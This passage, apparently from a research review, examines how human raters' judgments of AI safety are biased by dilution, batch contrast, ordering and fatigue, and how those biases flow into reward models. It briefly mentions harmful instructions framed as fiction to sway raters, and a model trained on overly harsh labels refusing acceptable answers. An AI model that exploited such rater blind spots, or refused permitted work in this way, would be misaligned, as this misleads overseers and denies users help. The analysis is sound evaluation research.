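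In one version, participants see somebody holding a scoop of ice cream, a cone or both, and judge which of two shops it came from. The screen shows everything each shop sold that day, and participants give their answer as a ratio. If shop A sold six of those scoops and shop B sold two, the evidence favours A by 3 to 1. Adding a neutral cone, which both shops sold equally often, multiplies 3 to 1 by 1 to 1, so the right answer is still 3 to 1.

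Participants gave stronger answers when they saw the telling item alone than when they saw it with a neutral one, which is the usual dilution effect. But their answers for the telling item alone were too strong, and adding the neutral item brought them down to roughly the right level.

Sanborn and colleagues suggest that people fill in missing information in a biased way. Shown only a scoop that points to shop A, they seem to imagine a cone that also points to shop A. If the scoop and the imagined cone each favour A by 2 to 1, the combined evidence appears to be 2 × 2 = 4 to 1, twice as strong as it should be. Someone who only half believes in the imagined cone would answer somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1. People who are shown a real, neutral cone have no need to imagine one, so they don't add this extra evidence.

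Ignoring an unseen cone is correct. It could be any cone the shops sell, and the probabilities of those possibilities add up to 1 for each shop, so not seeing the cone favours neither shop.

If people fill in missing items, their answers should depend on what they think could be missing. The researchers varied what could be missing by changing the shops' stock. In one condition, every scoop and every cone was informative, so any cone a participant imagined had to be evidence for one shop or the other. In another, one of the two parts was always neutral. They also varied whether participants saw single items or combinations first. Across the five experiments, biased filling-in explained the results best. Sanborn, Tripp and colleagues (2017) have published data from this work in *Combination rules in information integration*.

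A dilution experiment on raters would need gold items, meaning responses with a known correct score. Suppose raters score a dangerous passage as severe when they see it alone, and as moderate when they see it inside a full response. The harmless text may have hidden the danger. Or the raters who saw only the passage may have assumed that the rest of the response was just as bad, or that it supplied the missing steps, while those who saw the full response knew that it didn't. Both explanations would produce the same gap between the scores, so the experimenter would have to compare both sets of ratings with the correct score to tell them apart.

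Whether it would help to show raters the dangerous passage alone also depends on which explanation is right. If raters are too lenient with full responses, it should make their scores more accurate. If Sanborn and colleagues' explanation applies, the scores are already accurate, and showing the passage alone would make them too harsh. A developer who trained a model on those harsher scores would teach it to refuse or water down acceptable answers.

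Their explanation doesn't cover all the evidence. In Shanteau's bead task, participants' first estimate was already too low, and the uninformative beads moved it further from the right answer. In the face experiment, the weak half of a split face made people choose the wrong family more often. The resets that Albertazzi and colleagues observed were also mistakes, because participants threw away good evidence. In the team's simulations, resets made beliefs less accurate and delayed decisions. The team adds that a communicator could exploit this without lying, by supplying true but useless details.

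The type of task may determine which error people make. An ice cream without a cone has something missing, so people are likely to wonder about the rest, while a sequence of two beads is already complete. The experiments with descriptions of people could produce either error. Somebody who knows only that a student studies three hours a week may imagine the rest and picture a student who is lazy in every respect. Since nobody can calculate the right grade for that student, the original results can't show whether the detail about houseplants made people's predictions worse or better.

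Most raters see a whole response and have nothing to fill in, but the results with beads, faces and detective stories are reasons to doubt that their scores need no correction. That would be true if filling-in were the only cause of dilution, and the errors would then occur mainly where people judge excerpts.

### Whether bad facts count for more

Harmful material might be partly protected from dilution, because people tend to give bad facts more weight than good ones. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) describe this negativity bias as well documented in research on how people revise their moral judgements. For example, a single theft can ruin a reputation built over years of honest dealing, and one generous act seldom repairs it. Raters with this bias would judge a response mostly by its worst paragraph, which is often the aim of a safety policy.

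How much protection it gives depends on whether a bad fact "counts for more" by having a larger weight in the averaging formula or a more extreme value. In the earlier example, the tennis reduced the prediction's distance from average by 20%, from 0.5 to 0.4. A larger weight makes this dilution smaller. If the hours of study had a weight of 3 instead of 1, the tennis would move the prediction from −0.75 to −0.67, a reduction of only 11%. A more extreme value doesn't have this effect. If the hours of study had a value of −2 and the usual weight of 1, the tennis would move the prediction from −1 to −0.8, which is again a 20% reduction but twice as large in points as in the original example.

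The little evidence available doesn't suggest that bad facts are well protected from dilution. *The Moral Dilution Effect* found that dilution was more robust for bad people than for good people, which is the opposite of what one would expect if bad facts simply had more weight. The result would make sense if bad acts had more extreme values, because the larger shift in judgement would be easier to detect, but the researchers did not set out to separate weight from value. Tetlock and Boettger's experiment was too small to settle the matter. *Forming Evaluations of Moral Character*, which reports preregistered studies with 720 participants in total, notes that researchers had not previously studied empirically how people prioritise and combine several pieces of information about somebody's character.

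The negativity bias can also reverse. Kim and colleagues ran three studies in which new information put earlier behaviour in a different light. A man who smashes a car window looks like a vandal until one learns, say, that a child was trapped inside on a hot day. People revised their judgements more when such information made a bad act look good than when it made a good act look bad. This was partly because the information led them to attribute the behaviour to outside circumstances. When the new information was irrelevant, the negativity bias partly returned.

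This suggests that harmless text affects raters more when it offers an excuse for harmful content than when it is merely irrelevant. A response might present dangerous instructions as part of a novel or as training for safety inspectors. A rater who accepts that framing has changed her mind about what the instructions are for, which is different from diluting the danger with irrelevant facts. A tendency to give bad facts more weight may not prevent that change.

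## Harm inside a mostly harmless response, and the preference labels it gets

The averaging formula applies to a long answer with one dangerous passage much as it does to the description of Robert. Suppose a rater scores responses for harm from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme). She expects most responses to be fairly harmless, so her starting impression is 2, with a weight of 1. One response contains a passage with a harm value of 9, which she gives a weight of 3 because people tend to weigh bad facts more heavily. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

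If the dangerous passage is the whole response, her rating is

(1 × 2 + 3 × 9) / (1 + 3) = 29 / 4 = 7.25.

Three harmless passages, each with a value of 1 and a weight of 1, bring it down to

(29 + 3 × 1) / (4 + 3) = 32 / 7 = 4.57.

The dangerous passage hasn't changed, so anyone who follows it can do as much damage as before. But a developer who counts scores of 5 and above as harmful would now pass the response.

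A rater who gives the dangerous passage more weight lowers her rating less when harmless passages are added. If the dangerous passage has a weight of 12, the same three harmless passages lower her rating only from 8.46 to 7.06, still well above the cut-off. But 12 is a large weight, four times that of the harmless passages combined.

Guidelines could instead tell raters to score a response by its worst passage. The rating is then 9 with or without the harmless text, because raters don't average the passages. This rule suits a policy based on whether a response could enable serious harm, but it makes false alarms more likely. If a rater wrongly sees danger in 2% of harmless passages and her mistakes are independent, a response with 20 harmless passages has a 33% chance of containing at least one she misreads, which is enough for her to rate the whole response as harmful. The rule also doesn't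 help when a rater never notices the dangerous passage.

### From a harm score to a reward

Developers often train on choices between responses instead of scores. The usual way to connect the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

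P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

This S-shaped curve is called the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%.

Suppose the harmful response scores 2 − 0.4 × harm, where 2 is its usefulness, and its rival is a safe but unhelpful answer that scores 0. At a harm rating of 7.25, the harmful response scores −0.9 and has a 29% chance of being preferred. At 4.57, it scores 0.17 and has a 54% chance. The table shows the same calculation for the other ways of rating the response.

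| How the rater judges harm | Harm rating, dangerous passage alone | Harm rating, with harmless text | Chance of winning, alone | Chance of winning, with harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, danger has weight 3 | 7.25 | 4.57 | 29% | 54% |
| Average, danger has weight 12 | 8.46 | 7.06 | 20% | 30% |
| Worst passage only | 9 | 9 | 17% | 17% |

Even the rater who gives the danger a weight of 12 becomes 1.5 times as likely to choose the harmful response, although her harm rating stays far from the cut-off. The example also holds usefulness at 2. If raters find the longer response more useful as well as less harmful, they will be even more likely to choose it.

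The reward model learns from these choices. As Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, explain, training a Bradley-Terry reward model means minimising

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response),

where P comes from the formula above and the scores are the model's own. The loss is small when the model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one. If raters label the same pair many times and a share p of them choose the harmful response, the total loss is lowest when the harmful response leads by ln(p / (1 − p)). With p at 29%, that lead is −0.9, so the model scores the safe answer higher. With p at 54%, it is about +0.2, and the model scores the harmful answer higher. A language model that developers then train against these scores has a reason to write the harmful one.

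Hiring more raters doesn't solve this problem, because a majority vote reduces errors only when each rater is more likely than not to choose correctly. Suppose five people judge the pair independently and the majority decides. If each has a 29% chance of choosing the harmful response, the majority chooses it 15% of the time. If each has a 54% chance, the majority chooses it 58% of the time.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about a different error. They suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' preferences in the same direction, and that the shift could remain after pooling and enter the reward model. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. Still, the mathematics is the same whatever causes a shared shift, and so is their warning that quality control checks based on disagreement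 won't find an error that most raters make.

Dilution can also weaken a label without reversing it. Wang and colleagues asked raters how much better the preferred response was, from 1 (slightly) to 3 (much), and tried multiplying the loss by that number. A rater who would have called the safe answer "much better" might call it only "slightly better" when harmless text surrounds the dangerous part of the other response. Her label still favours the safe answer, but it counts for a third as much. Developers have a reason to use this method, because it raised overall accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 91.5% to 92.7%.

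When raters rank several responses, one mistake can produce more than one wrong label. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which presents a training method that treats safety separately from helpfulness, collected three to six responses to each prompt and formed every possible pair. A set of k responses gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so six responses give 15. If raters rank a dangerous response two places too high because most of its text is harmless, two of those 15 labels are wrong.

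If raters consistently penalise dangerous passages too lightly in long, pleasant answers, the reward model can do the same when it scores responses that no person has rated. It may also add its own errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favour vague and jargon-heavy answers more than people do, and *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that one model used as a judge generally detected fewer errors as responses grew longer.

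### Flaws that people overlook

Dilution has not been tested directly on raters, and the closest human experiments are about mistakes in answers. They mostly measure whether people notice a flaw, not how heavily they weigh it.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge whether a language model's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions were correct. Seven answers were wrong. The researchers sorted the answers into three groups by length and estimated how often participants judged them correctly.

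| Length of answer | Wrong answers judged correctly (95% interval) | Right answers judged correctly (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Participants did worst on the short wrong answers, the opposite of what we would expect if extra text simply hid errors. But there were only seven wrong answers across the three groups, so the pattern may depend on which questions fell in each. The longest answer was only 150 words. The researchers also put every error in the final conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact, so nobody had to find a bad passage in the middle of a long text. The more worrying result is that participants accepted most of the short and long wrong answers, when random guessing would have caught half.

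Tone may matter more than length. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers then checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall and missed more of them in the assertive answers. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks aren't a perfect standard, but such misses would matter for safety, because a rater who would question dangerous advice from a hesitant writer might accept it in a confident, professional tone. This differs from dilution because the dangerous passage has the same tone as the text around it.

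In the same study, Hosking and colleagues found that some flaws have little effect on an overall score. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 outputs, while another group rated the same outputs for quality from 1 to 5. By the researchers' estimate, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The raters may have missed the factual errors, or seen them and not minded. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but it appeared in fewer than 1% of the outputs, too few for the experiment to detect an effect.

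*Style Over Substance* (2023) suggests that raters miss errors. Its crowd raters gave fairly similar ratings to models with and without factual errors in their answers, apparently because they did little fact-checking. Both people and language models tended to prefer longer answers, though experts did so least. This preference could raise the rating of a padded harmful response even if the padding did not change how dangerous it seemed.

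Experts also miss serious flaws. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of these on average, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without edits, and that 90% of all the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

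Two of the four errors were failures to recognise an emergency, one a possible blood clot and the other a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child, which the draft treated as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 physicians caught the second. The averaging formula doesn't describe errors like these well, because the harm lies in what the draft left out and there is no dangerous passage for the rest of the text to dilute. A rule about the worst passage wouldn't help either. The researchers offer another explanation, that physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, which would be an effect of the other drafts in the batch.

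People who know the facts sometimes catch a false passage in otherwise accurate text. In the study *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the passage, and the one who left it in had the least experience. This is a single passage, and an invented procedure may be easier to spot than a wrong dose or a missing warning.

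### How reliable a preference label is

Dilution would most affect close calls, so it matters how firmly raters hold their preferences. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They chose the same answer again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

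Raters would repeat their choice 68% of the time if they never called a pair equal and each had an 80% chance of picking the answer she generally favours, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In a Bradley-Terry model, a response that wins 80% of the time scores about 1.4 points higher than its rival. Dilution raised the harmful response's score by 1.07 points in the worked example, which would close most of that gap. The real participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changed answers may have involved ties rather than reversals. None of their comparisons was about safety.

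Agreement between raters is also moderate. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.489 before filtering and 0.843 after the researchers kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely.

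That filter makes sense when the outlier is careless, but it can also delete the only correct judgement. If four raters skim a long answer and a fifth finds the dangerous paragraph, the fifth is the outlier, and removing that label raises measured agreement. This could also happen if dilution affects most raters but not all. The varied responses to neutral clues in the Siena experiment suggest it might. For safety labels, a lone strong objection is a reason to have someone check the response again before the objection is discarded.

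Pooled preferences can be very reproducible even when individual labels aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a set of human judgements about advertisements in model responses, reports that overall preferences had a reliability of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect, across repeated random splits of the data into halves. But if the raters share a bias, both halves will show it, so high reliability doesn't show that the preferences are right.

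Some labels may not record a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two datasets in which people had scored the same or very similar material more than once. In one, PRISM, a participant scored a model's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues reviewed 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 57% of these the content gave the rater no basis for a stable opinion. In another 32%, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot from whatever stood out at the time.

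Harmless text could do the most damage in the second kind, because it changes what stands out. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. One participant gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rewording of it. Across pairs of requests with the same meaning, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Raters who were less consistent than the median also scored harm about 13 points lower on average, a gap that random mistakes would not normally produce. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may come from the scale, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce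 better reward models. If the pattern holds for model responses, though, the raters whose judgements are easiest to sway also let more harmful content through.

### Asking about harm separately

An overall preference requires raters to weigh danger against usefulness, and the developer sees only the result. *Safe RLHF* tested asking crowdworkers separately which response was more helpful and which was safer. The crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference for the same kind of response. The researchers inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate ones but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

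Training on the overall preferences made the model noticeably more helpful but improved its safety much less than the full *Safe RLHF* method did. That method uses a different training procedure as well as different labels, so its larger safety improvement can't be attributed to the labels alone. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%.

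In the worked example, asking about safety separately removes the 2 points for usefulness from the comparison. Dilution would still lower the harmful response's rating from 7.25 to 4.57, but a rater would rank it as more harmful than a rival rated 1. The ranking would be wrong only if the rival's rating lay between 4.57 and 7.25. Asking separately therefore prevents useful content from making up for danger, but irrelevant content can still make the danger look smaller, and a rater who had to call the response safe or unsafe could still get it wrong.

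Developers need the safe-or-unsafe labels because rankings alone don't show whether any response in a set is safe. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Safe RLHF* trains a "cost model" on both the safety rankings and the safe-or-unsafe labels, which fixes the scale's zero so that responses above it count as harmful and those below it as harmless. Under the rater guidelines for *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of human safety preferences, each answer gets a safety label before raters rank the set for safety, and raters rank the answers separately on everything else. This order could limit dilution in the rankings, but it would also carry over any mistake in the first label.

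Developers can break the question down further by asking raters about one rule at a time. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe how DeepMind trained Sparrow, a model that answers questions in conversation. The researchers wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Each participant received one rule, tried to get the model to break it, and recorded whether it did. The researchers used these judgements to train one reward model to predict rule violations, and used ordinary choices between responses to train others to predict preferences. The finished Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of conversations in which participants tried to make it do so.

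Asking raters about one rule leaves less room for dilution, because a single threat breaks a rule against threats however polite the other sentences are. Raters can then apply the worst-passage rule without thinking about averages. Glaese and colleagues didn't test whether this reduces dilution, and their participants knew what to look for because they had just spent a conversation trying to provoke one particular violation. Most raters lack that advantage. Somebody who checks an unfamiliar response against 23 rules has much more to keep in mind, and could fail to record a danger that no rule covers. Even with a single rule, participants sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken it.

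Asking raters about one quality at a time doesn't fully separate their judgements either. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither depends on the question. Their low opinion of the answer had affected their other judgements, and a high opinion might make a rater less ready to judge that a response broke a safety rule.

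The best evidence against breaking judgements down into criteria comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked 51 lawyers to evaluate them. The lawyers scored each document against a detailed list of criteria for some tasks and chose the better of two documents for others. The document intended to be better won 66.9% of the direct comparisons but only 54.2% of the comparisons based on scores (chance is 50%). Choosing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement compared with 4.7 for scoring.

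Part of the advantage may come from length, because the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues asked returning lawyers to judge 300 more pairs in which the researchers had reversed which document was longer. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' success above chance in direct comparisons was associated with length. Without that share, the win rate would be about 56%, close to the figure for scoring, though length may have helped with scoring too. Longer legal work can also be better because it covers more, so this isn't necessarily a bias, but a preference for length would be harder to justify for harmful responses.

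Legal quality is spread across a whole document, and the lawyers' scores added up points from many criteria. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so most criteria did little to separate the documents. Safety often depends on one passage, and a safety checklist can fail a response for a single serious violation without adding up points. If it did add up points, a response could earn enough for its tone, structure and accuracy to offset those it loses for a dangerous instruction.

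Yang and colleagues suggest that criteria could guide a direct comparison instead of replacing it. For safety work, raters could first copy out the most dangerous passage in each response, answer the questions about rules, and then choose between the responses. Hosking and colleagues found that asking people about specific errors changes the overall scores they give. That would be a nuisance in most studies, but it could be useful here because raters would have the danger fresh in mind when they chose.

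## Harmful responses rated one by one among harmless ones

When a rater scores responses one at a time, each response is a separate target, so the dilution effect doesn't directly predict how harmless neighbours affect a harmful one's score. The neighbours can still shift that score in either direction. In a contrast effect, people judge an item as further from its neighbours than they would if they saw it alone, so a harmful response looks worse among harmless ones. In an assimilation effect, they judge it as closer, so the harmful response looks better and gets the kind of lenient score that people might blame on dilution.

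No experiment seems to have varied the harmless responses rated alongside a harmful one and measured how the harmful one's score changed. The available evidence comes from psychology experiments and from studies of people who label tweets, comments and translations.

### Range and rank

The psychologist Allen Parducci developed a formula for contrast. As Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, explains it, people judge an item partly by where it lies between the lowest and highest items they have seen, and partly by how many of those items it outranks:

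J = wR + (1 − w)F.

J is the judgement on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the share of the range that lies below the item, F is the share of the other items that rank below it, and w is the weight people give to the range.

Suppose a batch of 20 responses runs from severity 0 to severity 10, and a rater gives range and rank equal weight. A response of severity 6 has an R of 0.6. In a mostly harmless batch, it might outrank 18 of the other 19 responses, so F is 18/19 = 0.95 and the judgement is 0.77, or 7.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. In a batch where it outranks only 12, F is 0.63 and the judgement is 0.62, or 6.2 on the same scale. A developer who removes everything rated 7 or higher would remove the response from the first batch but not from the second. In this example, the response is rated as more severe when more of the batch is harmless, which is the opposite of dilution.

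By the same formula, raters are most likely to be lenient when the other responses in the batch are worse. Testers who deliberately provoke a model can fill a batch with severe material. If the response of severity 6 outranks only four of the others, its rating falls to 4.1. A single extreme response can also lower the rating by stretching the range. If the response of severity 6 is the worst in its batch, R and F are both 1, so the judgement is also 1. Replacing one harmless response with one of severity 10 lowers that judgement to 0.77.

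Parducci lists ten comparisons from published experiments on things such as the size of squares, the sweetness of drinks and the pleasantness of faces. In all ten, people rated an item near the middle of the range higher when low values were more common, by 0.11 to 0.42 on the scale from 0 to 1. The gap of 0.16 in the example is therefore not unusually large. But participants in such experiments are not given definitions of the ratings, whereas safety guidelines usually define each severity level. A rater who sticks to those definitions has less reason to judge each response relative to the rest of the batch.

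People seem to use rank when they judge wrongdoing. In *Sentencing, severity, and social norms*, how serious participants considered their own illegal software downloading depended on how they thought the amount compared with other people's, not on the amount itself.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that is a closer parallel to rating work. Participants acted as ethics reviewers and approved or rejected 240 proposals for scientific studies. After 96 decisions, the researchers made unethical proposals rarer for one group. That group began to reject ambiguous proposals like those it had approved before, while a group with an unchanged mix kept its standard. The same shift occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening. When participants judged whether dots were blue, the shift persisted even if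 the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to be consistent. Levari and colleagues did not test the warning or the payment with the proposals.

If raters react in the same way, they will flag more borderline responses when few in the queue are harmful, which means more false alarms. But rarity can also make people miss the items they are looking for. Ratings of clearly dangerous responses should shift less, since the change in the ethics experiment affected ambiguous proposals.

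Contrast may also be weaker when the worse item comes first. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports seven experiments in which 6,075 American adults judged immoral acts of varying severity. People readily condemned a worse act more strongly after judging a milder one. When the worse act came first, they often condemned the milder one just as strongly, apparently because calling it less bad could look like excusing it. A rater who has just scored a horrifying response might therefore be reluctant to give the next one a low harm score. That would offset some of the leniency that Parducci's formula predicts in a batch of severe material, at least if the rater cares how the scores look to others.

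### The influence of the previous item

Parducci's formula treats the batch as a whole, but the item immediately before may have an influence of its own. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this in existing datasets with the regression

Y(t) = β0 + β1·Y(t−1) + β2·Gold + noise.

Y(t) is the label a worker gives to the current item, Y(t−1) is the label the same worker gave to the previous item, and Gold is the expert label for the current item. If workers judge each item on its merits, β1 should be zero. A positive β1 means labels shift towards the previous label, and a negative β1 means they shift away from it.

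Two of the datasets had only two possible labels. In one, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, which of two events happened first. For these, Mathur and colleagues used logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a label, and controlled for how often each worker chose it. After they excluded workers who gave every item the same label, β1 was −0.192 for the sentences and −0.511 for the events. For the events, choosing a label therefore multiplied the odds of choosing it again by e^−0.511, or 0.6. A worker with an even chance of choosing "true" after "false" would have a 38% chance of choosing it after "true".

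Two possible causes are contrast and the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. Earlier research found the gambler's fallacy in the decisions of loan officers, asylum judges and baseball umpires. It seems more plausible than contrast for the events, because it is hard to see how the order of one pair could make the next pair look reversed.

Either cause would make a safety rater more likely to pass a harmful response that comes straight after one the rater has flagged. This could be a problem if similar prompts sit together in a queue, since they are likely to produce similar failures. The resulting miss might look like dilution, but the harmful response before it would be the cause. The rater would be more likely to flag a harmful response that followed a harmless one.

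Translation ratings showed the opposite pattern. Workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well each translation captured the meaning of a reference text. Among workers who passed the quality checks, scores moved slightly towards the previous score. After adjusting for each worker's use of the scale, Mathur and colleagues found that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher when they followed a high-scoring translation than when they followed a low-scoring one. The gap was still 0.12 when the researchers averaged the scores of 15 workers who had seen the translations in the same order.

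This pattern would make harmful responses look better after harmless ones. The effect was small for workers who did best on the quality checks, and it faded as they went on. Their β1 fell from 0.044 in the first third of a set of 100 translations to 0.015 in the last third. They may have needed time to settle on how to use the slider. Workers whose ratings failed the checks had a much larger β1 of 0.192, which did not fall in the same way. If safety scores behave the same way, a few practice items at the start of a session might remove much of the bias.

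The evidence is too thin to support a rule that yes-or-no decisions always produce contrast and sliding scales always produce assimilation. Mathur and colleagues found no clear effect in ratings of the emotions in news headlines, perhaps because workers rated six other qualities before they returned to the same one. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), who scored texts on a scale, described contrast. After several highly subjective texts in a row, the annotator tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores.

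### Fewer flags later in the batch

Raters' judgments may also change simply because they have been working for a while. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) studied 908 American crowdworkers who labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, in batches of 50. The last tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. Workers labelled roughly 31% of the first tweets as hate speech, so that rate fell by about one-eleventh over a batch.

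Batches often contain more than 50 items, so the decline could be larger in practice. It could also level off, but this dataset cannot show whether it does.

Beck and colleagues suspect that fatigue or boredom caused the decline in flags over the batch. Their five versions of the task differed in whether workers gave both labels on one screen and in which question came first. If earlier questions and tweets had changed how workers understood later ones, the decline should have varied between versions in a way that made sense. It was statistically significant in five of the ten combinations of version and label, but those five followed no clear pattern. Every version had the same workload, two labels for each of 50 tweets, and none showed a significant increase in flags over the batch.

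The task's layout made a bigger difference than a tweet's position. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), who first published the data in *Annotation Sensitivity*, report that workers labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when they judged hate speech and offensive language on the same screen, and 33.5% when they judged all 50 tweets for hate speech before going through them again for offensive language.

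The evidence for fatigue has several weaknesses. All 15 people who labelled a batch saw it in the same order, so Beck and colleagues could not compare labels for the same tweet early and late in a batch, or separate fatigue from contrast, assimilation and learning. They also acknowledge that a fault in the randomisation might have produced the decline. The decline is less certain than it appears, because the reported margins of error are about what one would get by treating all 44,550 labels as independent, even though each tweet supplied up to 15 of them at a single position. Without correct labels for the tweets, nobody can tell whether workers became too lenient by the end of a batch or were too strict at the start.

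More recent work covers longer periods but has the same difficulty in isolating fatigue. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, in seven batches of 500. Agreement between them, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Runs of identical labels also grew longer, which can be a sign of labelling with less attention. The average run rose from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Labels in the dataset's overall proportions would form runs of about 1.6 if randomly ordered, so the change is modest.

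Timing predicted agreement better than speed did. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The later batches overlapped with tests and deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days. Their standards may have drifted between sessions, or studying may have tired them. Either could have lowered agreement even if the labelling itself didn't tire them. The researchers measured agreement rather than leniency, so the result doesn't show that tired raters let more harmful material through.

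Many analyses of harmful-language labels can't detect these effects. For example, *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed more than 205,000 labels from four datasets using models that account for differences between raters and between items, but not for an item's batch or its place in the order. By contrast, *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) extends a standard model of how strict raters are so that a rater's severity can vary with the order of the items. Developers can use such a model only if they have recorded the order in which each rater saw the items.

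### When the neighbour is part of the conversation

Unlike an unrelated item in the batch, an earlier message in the same conversation can change what the rated item means. For example, "Great argument!" is friendly after a good argument and sarcastic after an insult. A rater who considers the earlier message is using relevant evidence, so the resulting change in the score is neither dilution nor a mistake.

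*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) measured how often context changes whether people judge a comment toxic. Two groups of crowdworkers labelled the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions, and one group also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment. The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were judged toxic only with the context and four only without it. In a larger dataset, workers called 1.5% of comments toxic when they saw the context and 0.6% when they did not, though the two groups labelled different comments.

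Context therefore made raters stricter on balance. Yue's (2026) study of news comments, *"You" Is Not Toxic*, points in the same direction. The original raters saw each comment alone, and they labelled replies to toxic comments as toxic 2.39 times as often as replies to harmless ones. For raters who also saw the preceding comment, the ratio was as high as 3.36. These raters may have recognised hostility that is invisible in the reply alone. They may also have let the preceding comment influence their judgement of the reply, which would be assimilation, and the ratio can't distinguish these two effects.

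For model outputs, the user's question often supplies this context. A list of quantities and temperatures means little until the rater sees what the user wanted to make. Raters should see the conversation a response belongs to, even if the other conversations in the batch bias their ratings. But more context is not always better. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers all the preceding comments in early trials, the workers tended to ignore them. The researchers solved this by showing only the previous comment and asking whether it was more, less or equally toxic.

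### A separate random order for each rater

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each rater the items in a different random order. A score can be modeled as the sum of the item's own value, the influence of the order, and the rater's personal error. Averaging across raters reduces the personal errors, but it doesn't reduce the influence of the order if every rater sees the same one.

Suppose a good predecessor raises a score by 0.09 standard deviations and a bad one lowers it by 0.09, which would produce the gap of 0.18 in the translation data. With a shared order, all 15 raters see the same predecessor, so their average is still off by 0.09. If each rater has a separate order and good and bad predecessors are equally likely, the typical error in the average is 0.09/√15, or about 0.02. Separate orders also prevent a form of cheating that Mathur and colleagues point out, in which somebody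 who controls a shared order could inflate a system's score by always placing its outputs after good ones.

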